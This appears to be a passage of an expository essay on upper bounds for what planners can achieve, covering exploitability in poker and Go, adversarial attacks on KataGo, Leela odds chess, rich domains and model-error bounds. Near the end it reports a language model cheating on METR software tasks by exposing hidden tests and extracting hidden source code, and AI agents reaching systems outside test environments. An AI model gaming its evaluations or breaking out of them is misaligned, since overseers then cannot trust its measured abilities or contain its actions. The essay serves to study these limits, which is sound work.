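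A *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against a particular opponent's strategy. B+C, worth 19, is the best response to the rival who always takes A. The *exploitability* of a strategy is the difference between the minimax value and the strategy's score against its best response. Always taking A has an exploitability of 10, because it lets the contractor earn 19 instead of 9.

For a planner in a zero-sum game, the quantities line up like this:

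score the planner's strategy guarantees ≤ minimax value ≤ score of the best response to a given opponent

An upper bound on the minimax value limits what a planner can achieve against a perfect opponent. The planner may exceed this bound against a fallible opponent, where the limit is the minimax value plus that opponent's exploitability.

The difference can be large because a strategy that is safe against everyone may do little to punish mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random scores zero on average against every opponent, including one who always plays rock. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured this effect in Leduc poker, a game with a very small deck. They played a nearly unexploitable strategy against a program with obvious weaknesses. The strategy won 0.72 per game, about 30% of what a best response would have won.

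### Proving a game's value without visiting every position

*Alpha-beta pruning* finds the exact minimax value while skipping moves that can't affect it. The contractor's game has 17 affordable plans and five possible replies to each, giving 85 outcomes. Suppose the program starts with B+C and tries all five replies. The worst leaves 9, so the contractor can guarantee 9. The program then looks at A+D+E and first tries the reply that takes A, which leaves 5. It can drop this plan without trying the other four replies, because they can't raise the plan's worst case above 5. If the program always tries the most damaging reply first, it needs only one reply for each of the remaining 16 plans and finishes after 5 + 16 = 21 outcomes.

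In deeper games, the program keeps two numbers as it searches. Alpha is the highest score the planner can already guarantee, and beta is the lowest score the opponent can already limit the planner to. The program stops examining a position once it finds that the position is worth at most alpha or at least beta, because one of the players would avoid it.

How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it always tries the best move first, it needs to visit only about the square root of the number of positions in the tree. Chess has roughly 10^123 sequences of moves, so the program would still have to visit about 10^62 positions.

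Checkers is small enough to solve. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta announced in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, and the proof required examining about 10^14, or one in five million. The team computed the value of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start until they reached positions they had already evaluated. In 2023, Hiroki Takizawa announced a computation showing that Othello, with roughly 10^28 positions, is also a draw.

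These results give the value of the normal starting position and a way to secure it, but not the value of every other position. They also depend on correct programs, since an error in one stored value can spread to every earlier position whose value is calculated from it.

### Finding a poker program's weaknesses

Alpha-beta pruning works when both players can see the whole position. In poker, players hold private cards, and the right move depends on what a player might have done with other cards. Two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes has about 10^14 decision points. In 2015, a program called Cepheus essentially solved this version, using over 900 years of processor time. The *no-limit* version, where players can bet any number of their chips, can have over 10^160 decision points.

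Nobody can compute an exact best response in a game of that size. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced *local best response* (LBR), a substitute that takes little computation. It needs access to the strategy of the program being tested.

1. LBR gives equal probability to every pair of cards the opponent might hold. After each of the opponent's actions, it updates these probabilities according to how often the opponent would take that action with each pair.
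2. For each possible bet, it calculates how likely the opponent is to fold and how likely LBR is to win if the opponent stays in. It assumes that nobody will bet again.
3. It makes the bet with the highest expected winnings, or folds if none is positive.

If LBR owes nothing to stay in the hand, the expected value of a bet of size a is

f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × a]

where f is the probability that the opponent folds and w is LBR's probability of winning if they don't. Suppose the pot is 10 and LBR has a 40% chance of winning without a bet, which is worth 4. If a bet of 10 would make the opponent fold half the time, and LBR would win 30% of the remaining hands, the bet is worth 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 4.5. LBR therefore bets, even though its hand is probably worse.

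LBR's average winnings are a lower bound on what a best response would win, because LBR plays a legal strategy. Lisý and Bowling tested LBR on four programs from the annual computer poker competition and on a fifth that distinguished every possible hand but considered only a few bet sizes. The table shows LBR's winnings in big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet) for four of the five programs.

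| What LBR could do | Hyperborean 2013 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Program with exact cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.41 | −0.42 |
| Also bet the pot or everything, last two rounds only | 4.04 | 4.02 | 2.60 | −0.54 |
| Choose from 56 bets, all rounds | 0.62 | 0.76 | 2.43 | 1.61 |
| Choose from 56 bets, last two rounds only | 5.06 | 3.76 | 3.30 | 2.40 |

Each column contains several lower bounds on the same quantity, so the highest is the tightest. For all four competition programs, the highest bound was above 3.18 big blinds per hand with 97.5% confidence. They would have lost only 0.75 by folding every hand. Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 competition, where less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three. Their results against each other were almost no guide to how much a well-informed opponent could win.

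The lower rows also show how loose such a bound can be. Giving LBR 56 bets in every round reduced its winnings from Hyperborean, because LBR looks only one action ahead and bet heavily before it had much information. Using a few standard bets, LBR lost 0.54 per hand against the program with exact cards, while a full best response using the same bets would have won 0.09. The bound of −0.54 is correct but useless, and someone who relied on it would have missed the 2.40 that LBR won with unusual bet sizes.

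### Learning a best response

LBR relies on a rule of thumb about poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a learning method called *approximate best response* (ABR), which can be used in almost any two-player zero-sum game. When the opponent's strategy is fixed, the opponent becomes part of the environment, and finding a best response becomes an ordinary single-player planning problem.

ABR uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Before each simulated game, it draws the opponent's hidden cards from their exact distribution, given how the opponent has played so far. It can't use the actual cards, because a real best response couldn't either. A neural network guides the search by suggesting moves and estimating who will win, and ABR trains this network on the results of its own games.

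In two games small enough for an exact calculation, ABR found between 86% and 99.6% of the true exploitability. Timbers and colleagues also compared ABR with LBR in a larger poker game, testing both against simple strategies whose exploitability can be calculated.

| Opponent | Share found by ABR | Share found by LBR |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Acts at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

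LBR did well against the opponent that always calls because it assumes the rest of the hand will be played that way. Beating random play requires looking several steps ahead, which only ABR does. Neither method is always better, so a tester should run both and report the higher result.

ABR also takes a lot of computation. In Leduc poker it needed 150 seconds, about five million times as long as the exact calculation, so it makes sense only when an exact calculation is impossible. For chess and Go, each run used 68 specialised processors for a day.

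The chess runs show that a failed attack proves little. ABR learned to beat a chess program taken from early in training, but not the same program after at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues think ABR never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. But the fully trained program was weak by chess standards and could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, so opponents that could do better than ABR already existed.

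### Certificates that bound exploitability from above

An upper bound on exploitability has to cover every possible response. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) shows how to compute such a bound while leaving much of the game unexplored. The method assumes that the opponent gets the best possible score in the unexplored parts, much as Barenboim and Indelman's bounds from unfinished searches assume an extreme score there. A best response computed under this assumption scores at least as much as the true best response.

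Suppose scores range from 0 to 10, and a defender's strategy keeps the probability of entering unexplored parts of the game below 1%, whatever the attacker does. Anything that happens in those parts can then add at most 0.1 to the attacker's average score. The explored part of the game and the two players' strategies form a certificate, which someone else can check in time proportional to its size rather than the size of the game.

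Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm builds a certificate step by step. It solves the explored part of the game twice, once with every unexplored score at its lowest and once with every unexplored score at its highest, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the minimax value. It then explores the positions the players would reach if each were optimistic about the unexplored parts. When no such positions remain, the two bounds are equal and the game is solved.

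| Game | Positions in the game | Positions explored | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel (a bidding game), 6 cards, bids visible | 2,006,323 | 21,948 | 1.1% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, bids hidden | 2,006,323 | 266,756 | 13.3% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards, bids hidden, prizes in random order | 8,530,656 | 1,854,858 | 21.7% |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks, at most 12 raises in a row | 3,578,472 | 337,312 | 9.4% |

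The version of Leduc poker that they solved is infinite because it allows unlimited raises. The algorithm found an exact solution by exploring about 337,000 positions. It never needed to go beyond 12 raises in a row, so the table counts only positions up to that limit.

Hidden information makes certificates larger, and some games have no small certificate. Zhang and Sandholm's example is repeated matching pennies, in which each player secretly chooses heads or tails in every round. One player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ. After each round, only one player learns what the other chose. Even an approximate certificate must include nearly the whole game, because good play is unpredictable in every round and so spreads over nearly all the branches.

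They also prove that if an algorithm can learn about a game only by exploring it, the time needed to find a certificate can grow exponentially with the size of the smallest certificate. The largest finite game they tested had 8.5 million positions, far fewer than Go or no-limit poker. For games as large as those two, testers mostly have lower bounds on exploitability and records of wins against ordinary opponents.

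### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go has been the clearest case of such a record failing. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, which beat two established Go programs in every game. ABR then learned to beat it reliably. When AlphaZero searched more, ABR took longer to find the exploit but still found it. ABR would keep playing until the board was almost full, and AlphaZero would then pass, judging that it was certain to win, and lose. The exploit depended on how computer Go counts the score. Human players would have removed ABR's stones that could not escape capture and awarded AlphaZero the game.

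In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published a later attack that did not depend on scoring rules. They trained an adversary against KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. The adversary won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late to save it.

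People could learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, used it without computer help to win 14 of 15 games against a bot running KataGo. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs that it had not been trained against.

The obvious defence is to train the program on the attack. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program.

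| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo's additional training on positions from the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of neural network (a vision transformer) | 78% |

Some of the defences worked well against the attacks known when the program was trained. But that success again shows only how the program performs against particular opponents, and each new adversary raised the lower bound on exploitability.

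Exploitability also doesn't distinguish a superhuman program with one fatal weakness from a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find an exploit. That better indicates the effort an attacker would need, but it is an estimate for one method of attack, and another may find a weakness sooner. Once someone publishes an exploit, using it may take very little effort, as Pelrine's games show.

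### Chess with missing pieces

Chess games played at *odds*, where the stronger player starts without some pieces, are a way to measure how far planning skill can make up for a worse starting position. Players usually value a queen at nine pawns, a rook at five, and a bishop or knight at three.

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (titotal, 2023) describes the author's games against Stockfish with various handicaps. titotal is an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100 on the international chess federation (FIDE) scale, where a master is rated about 2200. Without a handicap, titotal's chance of beating Stockfish was 1 in 1.3 million according to the rating formula.

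| Missing from Stockfish's side | Result for the amateur |
|---|---|
| Queen | One loss in ten games |
| Both bishops | Two wins in four games |
| Rook | First draw after about 20 games, first win after about 30 more |
| Knight | Lost every game |

The strategy at queen odds was simply to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. titotal concluded that intelligence cannot overcome a large enough disadvantage, and used this to argue that a superhuman AI would not necessarily win a conflict with humanity.

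These games provide only a lower bound on what the best possible planner could do without a queen. Stockfish chooses the moves that hold up best against strong replies, but at queen odds almost every move loses against perfect play, so the minimax value does little to distinguish between moves. To beat a human, a planner has to find positions in which that human is likely to make mistakes, which is a best-response problem.

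Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the same ideas as AlphaZero, has since taken this approach. The project's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that its ordinary neural networks played badly when giving odds, even with the engine configured for a weaker opponent. When both bishops were missing, a network tended to play as if they were still there. The developers therefore trained a network for games with missing pieces. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* adds that Leela's odds networks trained against programs that imitate human players.

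The results at queen odds changed dramatically. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, reports a survey of games from March and April 2025, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. A human needed a blitz rating of 2767 on the chess site Lichess to break even against Leela playing White without a queen. titotal's Lichess blitz rating was 1200. Under the rating formula, a player with that rating would score about one point in 8,000 games. The formula is unreliable for gaps this large, and titotal may have had more time to think against Stockfish, but a 90% win rate at queen odds clearly did not show the limit of what an engine could do.

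Even the best players now struggle with smaller odds in fast games. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Leela played a series of blitz games without one of its knights against Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, and won 14–2.

People do much better with more time. At the start of 2025, grandmaster Joel Benjamin played a match against Leela at knight odds with classical time limits, which allow a game to last for hours. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes a score of 4–3 to Benjamin with one game left, so Benjamin could no longer lose the match.

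Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares classical and blitz games at rook odds. The classical games took place in November 2025, with prize money for wins and draws. The blitz games were against grandmasters in the world's top 50.

| | Blitz | Classical |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the opponents | 2714 | 2166 |
| Leela's wins, draws and losses | 39, 11, 9 | 18, 8, 5 |
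| Rating that matches Leela's results | 2909 | 2321 |

The extra time improved the humans' performance by about 600 rating points. Leela played the classical games at blitz speed, up to 12 at once on a home computer, so more computation might have improved its results. Many of its opponents were young and probably better than their ratings. A human still had to play very accurately to win. Everyone who beat Leela scored at least 97% on Lichess's accuracy measure, and some players who scored over 90% lost.

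In another series of blitz games, Leela gave up its queen in exchange for one of the opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games. After a day of lopsided results, the organiser allowed players slightly more time. Masters and grandmasters then played over 400 games, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, finished ahead, by 20 points to 14. The next best player lost 25–32. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, which gave the human players many chances to make a mistake.

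How much planning skill extra material can offset depends on the player who has it, because stronger players waste less of the advantage. In a comment that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out that results from public games can also make Leela look stronger than it is. People who start winning consistently often stop or switch to smaller odds, while those who keep losing play on, and many players copy Leela's fast pace.

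titotal's general claim has held up better than the individual results. One commenter on the same data had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess. This player lost repeatedly to Leela at queen odds, but beat it within about ten games when it was missing both bishops and both knights. With so few pieces left, Leela could not create enough threats to keep the game complicated.

However, the handicap that is too large for an engine to overcome has changed a lot since 2023, and may change again. Leela's training used a model of human players in general. An engine that analyzed one person's past games could look for that person's particular mistakes, and would come closer to a true best response.

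## When the planner can use actions the model leaves out

Leela wins from a worse starting position, but only with legal moves on the board. A person who badly wanted to win could also bribe the opponent or move a piece while the opponent wasn't looking. A proof about chess positions doesn't cover these actions, just as the contractor's bound of 19 doesn't cover a bank that allows an overdraft. The practical value of an upper bound therefore depends on how fully the environment model covers what the planner can actually do.

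### Rich domains

Arbital, a reference website for which Yudkowsky wrote about AI alignment, uses the term *rich* for domains where this problem is serious. A domain is rich, relative to the people analysing it, to the extent that its space of plans is too large and irregular for them to search all the best ones, and their knowledge of the domain gives them no easy way to set absolute limits on what a plan can achieve.

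The second condition matters more for upper bounds. Conway's Soldiers meets the first condition because the starting army can be any size, but Conway still proved, by assigning weights to the squares, that no army can reach row 5.

Yudkowsky's *Logical game* distinguishes chess as a formal game from chess in the real world. In *logical chess*, the universe consists of a board and two players, and the rules of chess are its laws of physics. Of the two, only real-world chess is a rich domain. For a domain that is indisputably not rich, he has to use logical tic-tac-toe, because even real tic-tac-toe may have a human opponent whom a player could distract.

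Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists further ways to win a real game of chess, such as drugging the opponent or tampering with the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. Its general argument is that most things in the world interact with many others, so a model that leaves out most of them may also leave out a route to the goal. According to the page, we should assign at least a one-in-three chance that any superintelligence has options we can't foresee, unless it can do little more than report which mathematical statements have proofs, but the page doesn't explain how it arrives at that figure.

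Interaction does not always give a planner control, however. A pebble thrown on Earth exerts a gravitational pull on the Moon, but according to the same page, an AI probably couldn't make any use of this. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* also excludes problems whose best outcome is an isolated peak in a flat landscape, if no feasible amount of computation can find that peak. Kearns and colleagues' tree with one rewarded leaf is such a problem when the tree is deep enough. A better plan exists, but a more capable planner may be no more likely to find it.

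### Unforeseen plans and unknown rules

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds, and so can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice on the board, but containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock the pieces over. An agent need not be smarter than we are to be uncontainable, since a weaker program can also surprise us by searching strategies that people rarely consider. The computer scientist Yampolskiy treats the term as another name for the unpredictability of AI.

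An upper bound can hold even when we can't predict what the planner will do. Whichever jobs the contractor chooses, they are worth at most 19, as long as the model includes them all.

*Strong* uncontainability is a bigger problem. The agent knows facts that we don't, and can use them in plans that we wouldn't recognise as successful even if we saw them in advance. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not look like a solution to them, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. In such a case, the model lacks some of the rules as well as some of the plans. *Advanced agent properties* adds that we may then have no ready way to set a low upper bound on the agent's success, and compares this to people in the 10th century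 trying to set limits on the technology of the 20th.

### Limits that hold for any plan

One reply is that physics, information and resources limit every planner. The air conditioner example also supports this reply. The second law of thermodynamics limits a machine that moves heat from a room at 20°C to outside air at 35°C to about 19.5 units of heat for each unit of work. This limit applies to every design, including those that nobody has invented. An engineer can calculate it without knowing how any air conditioner works, but nobody in the 11th century could have done so because the second law was unknown.

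The strength of this reply depends partly on how complete our physics is. Even if it is complete, physical limits are often too loose to be useful. A message that persuades a guard to open a door takes almost no energy, so a limit on energy doesn't rule it out.

Limits based on the planner's information can be tighter. No method improves the odds of a planner that has one guess at a random six-digit code, and Majumdar and Pacelli's limits for robots with poor sensors also hold for any method. But these limits assume that the planner has no other source of information, such as a note with the code on it.

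A limit on resources can bound the value of actions that nobody has listed. Suppose the contractor knows that no job anywhere pays more than 2.5 per unit of cost. With a budget of 10, the jobs can't be worth more than 25 in total. This bound is looser than 19, but it holds without a list of jobs, as long as the budget counts all the money available.

Relaxations, certificates and limits on information hold even if we know nothing about how the planner searches. They fail if the planner has an action, a resource or a source of information that the proof leaves out. The limits on best-of-n sampling and quantilizers depend on the planner's method, so a limit for best-of-1,000 doesn't hold for a planner that draws a million plans. Forecasts based on results from smaller search budgets also depend on the method, and on the planner not underperforming on purpose.

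### When every probability may be slightly wrong

A model can include every action and still get the probabilities of their outcomes wrong. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If a model gives an action a 50% chance of success and the true chance is 50.1%, the distance is 0.001.

Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution of next states is within ε of the true one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, keep track of the probability that the two distributions have in common. After one step, this overlap is at least 1 − ε. Each further step preserves at least 1 − ε of it, so after H steps it is at least (1 − ε)^H. Any plan's chance of success in the real world therefore differs from its chance in the model by at most

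1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε

For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, Hε is 10 percentage points, and the exact expression is 9.5. If no plan succeeds more than 2% of the time in the model, the upper bound for the real world is 12%, or 11.5% with the exact expression. The 12% bound is six times the 2% bound in the model, even though each step is off by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Errors this small can add up to almost that much. Suppose the model leaves out an accident that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening at each step and makes the planner succeed immediately. A plan that succeeds 2% of the time in the model would then actually succeed about 11.3% of the time.

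The correction holds for every plan, including one chosen to exploit the errors, because ε limits the error for every action in the model, in every state. It doesn't cover actions missing from the model. If an available action leads to a state to which the model assigns zero probability, ε is 1 and the corrected bound is 100%.

Lobel and Parr also improve the *simulation lemma*, an older result about scores that add up over time. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible score is 100. For ε = 0.02, the older bound allows an error of 198, which is uninformative because it exceeds the highest possible score, while the new one allows 66. They show with an example that no tighter bound is possible in general. A planner that picks the best policy in the model can score below the true optimum by up to twice the allowed error, because the model may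 overestimate the chosen policy's score and underestimate the optimal policy's.

The model may also rank policies in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. For finite sets of states and actions, the paper proves that such a pair of policies exists whenever the model's ranking differs from the true ranking and neither ranking treats all policies as equal. Such a pair exists even among policies that are almost optimal.

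These reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead a planner can look without a large one. Let t be the largest reversal we are willing to accept. A reversal exceeds t if the model prefers one policy by more than t and reality prefers the other by more than t. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no reversal exceeds t if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

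((1 + t) + √((1 − t)² + 4t/ε)) / 2

For t = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 11 steps. Making the model ten times as accurate raises it only to 32.6.

### Why a small average error is not enough

All these results need a limit on the error in every state, but testers usually measure an average error on some set of data. An average of 0.001 could mean that the model is off by 0.001 everywhere, or that it is exactly right on 99.9% of the data and completely wrong on the rest. If a planner spent all its time in that 0.1%, its model would be wrong at every step.

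In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) explain that a model can badly underestimate costs in states where there is little data, which leads a planner looking for low costs to those states. Their guarantee for a plan made from a fixed dataset weakens in proportion to how much more often the plan visits some states and actions than the data did. They prove that this can't be avoided in general when all the data is collected before planning.

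For one particular policy, the average model error can be enough. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains a version of the simulation lemma that averages the error over the states and actions the policy reaches in the model. An upper bound has to hold for all policies, so it can't rely on one policy's average.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, observed the effect in simulated robots. Their planners use a neural network to predict what a camera will see after a sequence of actions, and search for the sequence whose predicted final image is closest to a picture of the goal. In Metaworld, a set of tasks such as opening a door, quadrupling the search reduced the predicted distance to the goal in 108 of 112 tasks. But the number of tasks solved fell from 45 to 43 with one network and rose from 27 to 34 with another, an increase that could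 be due to chance. In a simpler task, pushing a T-shaped block across a surface, the larger search raised the number of successes from 62 to 70 out of 96 with the first network and from 68 to 70 with the second.

To find the cause, they scored a known solution to each task with the same network. In all 67 Metaworld failures with the first network, the planner had found a sequence that the network rated at least as highly as the known solution, so more search would not have helped. In one case the network predicted an open door, but the real door stayed half open. The fault lay in the network's predictions rather than the measure of distance, which ranked a success above a failure on the same task 98% of the time when given images of what actually happened, but only 25% of the time when given the predictions.

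They also rounded the first network's numbers to 4 bits and left the block-pushing tasks and the planner unchanged. The share of failures in which the network ranked a bad plan above the known solution rose from 22% to 91%.

A stronger optimiser doesn't always exploit the model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares gradient-based planners with planners that use random sampling. When planning ten steps ahead, they all overestimated their reward by about 2 points, partly because of how the model estimated future rewards. The paper found no evidence that a method combining gradients with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone.

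In these experiments, the model predicted higher scores than the plans achieved. Such errors make a predicted score useless as a lower bound. An upper bound fails when a plan does better in reality than in the model.

### A bug in Q*bert

In the arcade game Q*bert, the player scores points by jumping between platforms. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an *evolution strategy* to train neural networks to play the game. In each round, the method tries 798 random variations of a network and moves the network towards the 50 that score highest.

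One network completed the first level and then jumped around, seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, and the network quickly gained close to a million points without the game advancing to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not know why this happens. The network could not trigger the bug reliably, and 22 of its 30 test games ended with a low score. The best networks from the other two training runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points.

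A maximum score calculated from the game's intended rules would have left out these points, but a correct upper bound calculated from its program would have included them, because the bug is part of the program. A planner that learns by playing the actual game can find such an action even if no one has described it.

Another network used ordinary rules in a strange way. When an enemy was next to it, it jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The network lost a life but earned enough points for killing the enemy to gain a new one, so it could repeat the trick over and over. A model based on the intended rules could include this plan, even if the model's author had never thought of it.

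### Three time horizons from one test

Language models also find actions that test designers wanted to exclude. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon at a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

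The estimate depends on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The first may be too low, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, and according to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR relied on other test results and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

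The highest figure includes results that the model obtained through forbidden actions. It is a poor measure of programming skill, but it is relevant to what the model might achieve when nothing prevents those actions. Forbidden actions can also extend beyond the test. In 2026, AI agents under test reached computer systems outside the test environment.

### Looking for what the model excludes

A useful first check is to list every assumption that rules out an action and ask what enforces it. In the contractor's model, there are only five jobs, nobody can do part of a job, and the bank allows no overdraft. The first assumption reflects only the jobs the contractor has heard of, and the last depends on a bank manager. METR's tasks relied on the model being unable to see the hidden tests, but only the test software enforced this, and it had weaknesses.

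The next check is to add the doubtful actions to the model and recalculate the bound. Suppose there is a sixth job, F, which costs 4 and is worth 7. The contractor can now do A+F for a total of 20, so the bound of 19 no longer holds. The looser bound of 21, which came from a price of 2 per unit of budget, still holds because F costs 8 at that price and is worth only 7. An overdraft of one unit would raise this bound by the same price of 2, to 23, and A+B would reach it.

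This only covers actions that somebody has thought of. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) describes a decision maker who doesn't know all the available actions and can use a special *explore* action to look for new ones. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) reports that whether the decision maker can learn to act optimally depends on how likely each further attempt is to find a new action if one exists. If attempt number t succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1), the chance of still having missed the action after 99 attempts is 1%. If the probability is 1/(t + 1)², that chance is 50.5%, and further attempts will never bring it below 50%. A long, fruitless search for loopholes is therefore strong evidence that none exist only if later attempts still have a reasonable chance of finding one.

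The model also needs testing where its best plans lead. Ross and Bagnell propose that the planner repeatedly make a plan, carry it out in the real system, add the results to the data and refit the model. Half of the new data comes from the current plan and half from a broader set of states and actions. This removes the penalty for plans that go outside the original data. But the guarantee still compares the result only with plans whose states and actions the broader set covers well, so it doesn't give an upper bound on all plans.

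*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a test of a similar cycle with a simulated robot arm. One of the models predicted that a cube would stick to the arm even when the grasp had missed it, and the planner exploited this error. After the researchers retrained the models on the planner's own attempts, success on the harder tasks rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with that model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another, but they still don't know when the problem will come back.

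To look for plans that the model underrates, we can assume the best about everything untested. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mentions a family of methods, including R-Max, that use this optimism to direct exploration towards uncertain places. Suppose the contractor knows that job F costs 4 and pays at most 9, but not exactly what it pays. If it pays 9, A+F is worth 22, so 22 is a valid upper bound. Since the plan that reaches this bound includes F, the contractor should ask F's client what the job pays. If the answer is 7, the bound falls to 20. If F could pay at most 5, A+F could not beat B+C, and the contractor would not need to ask.
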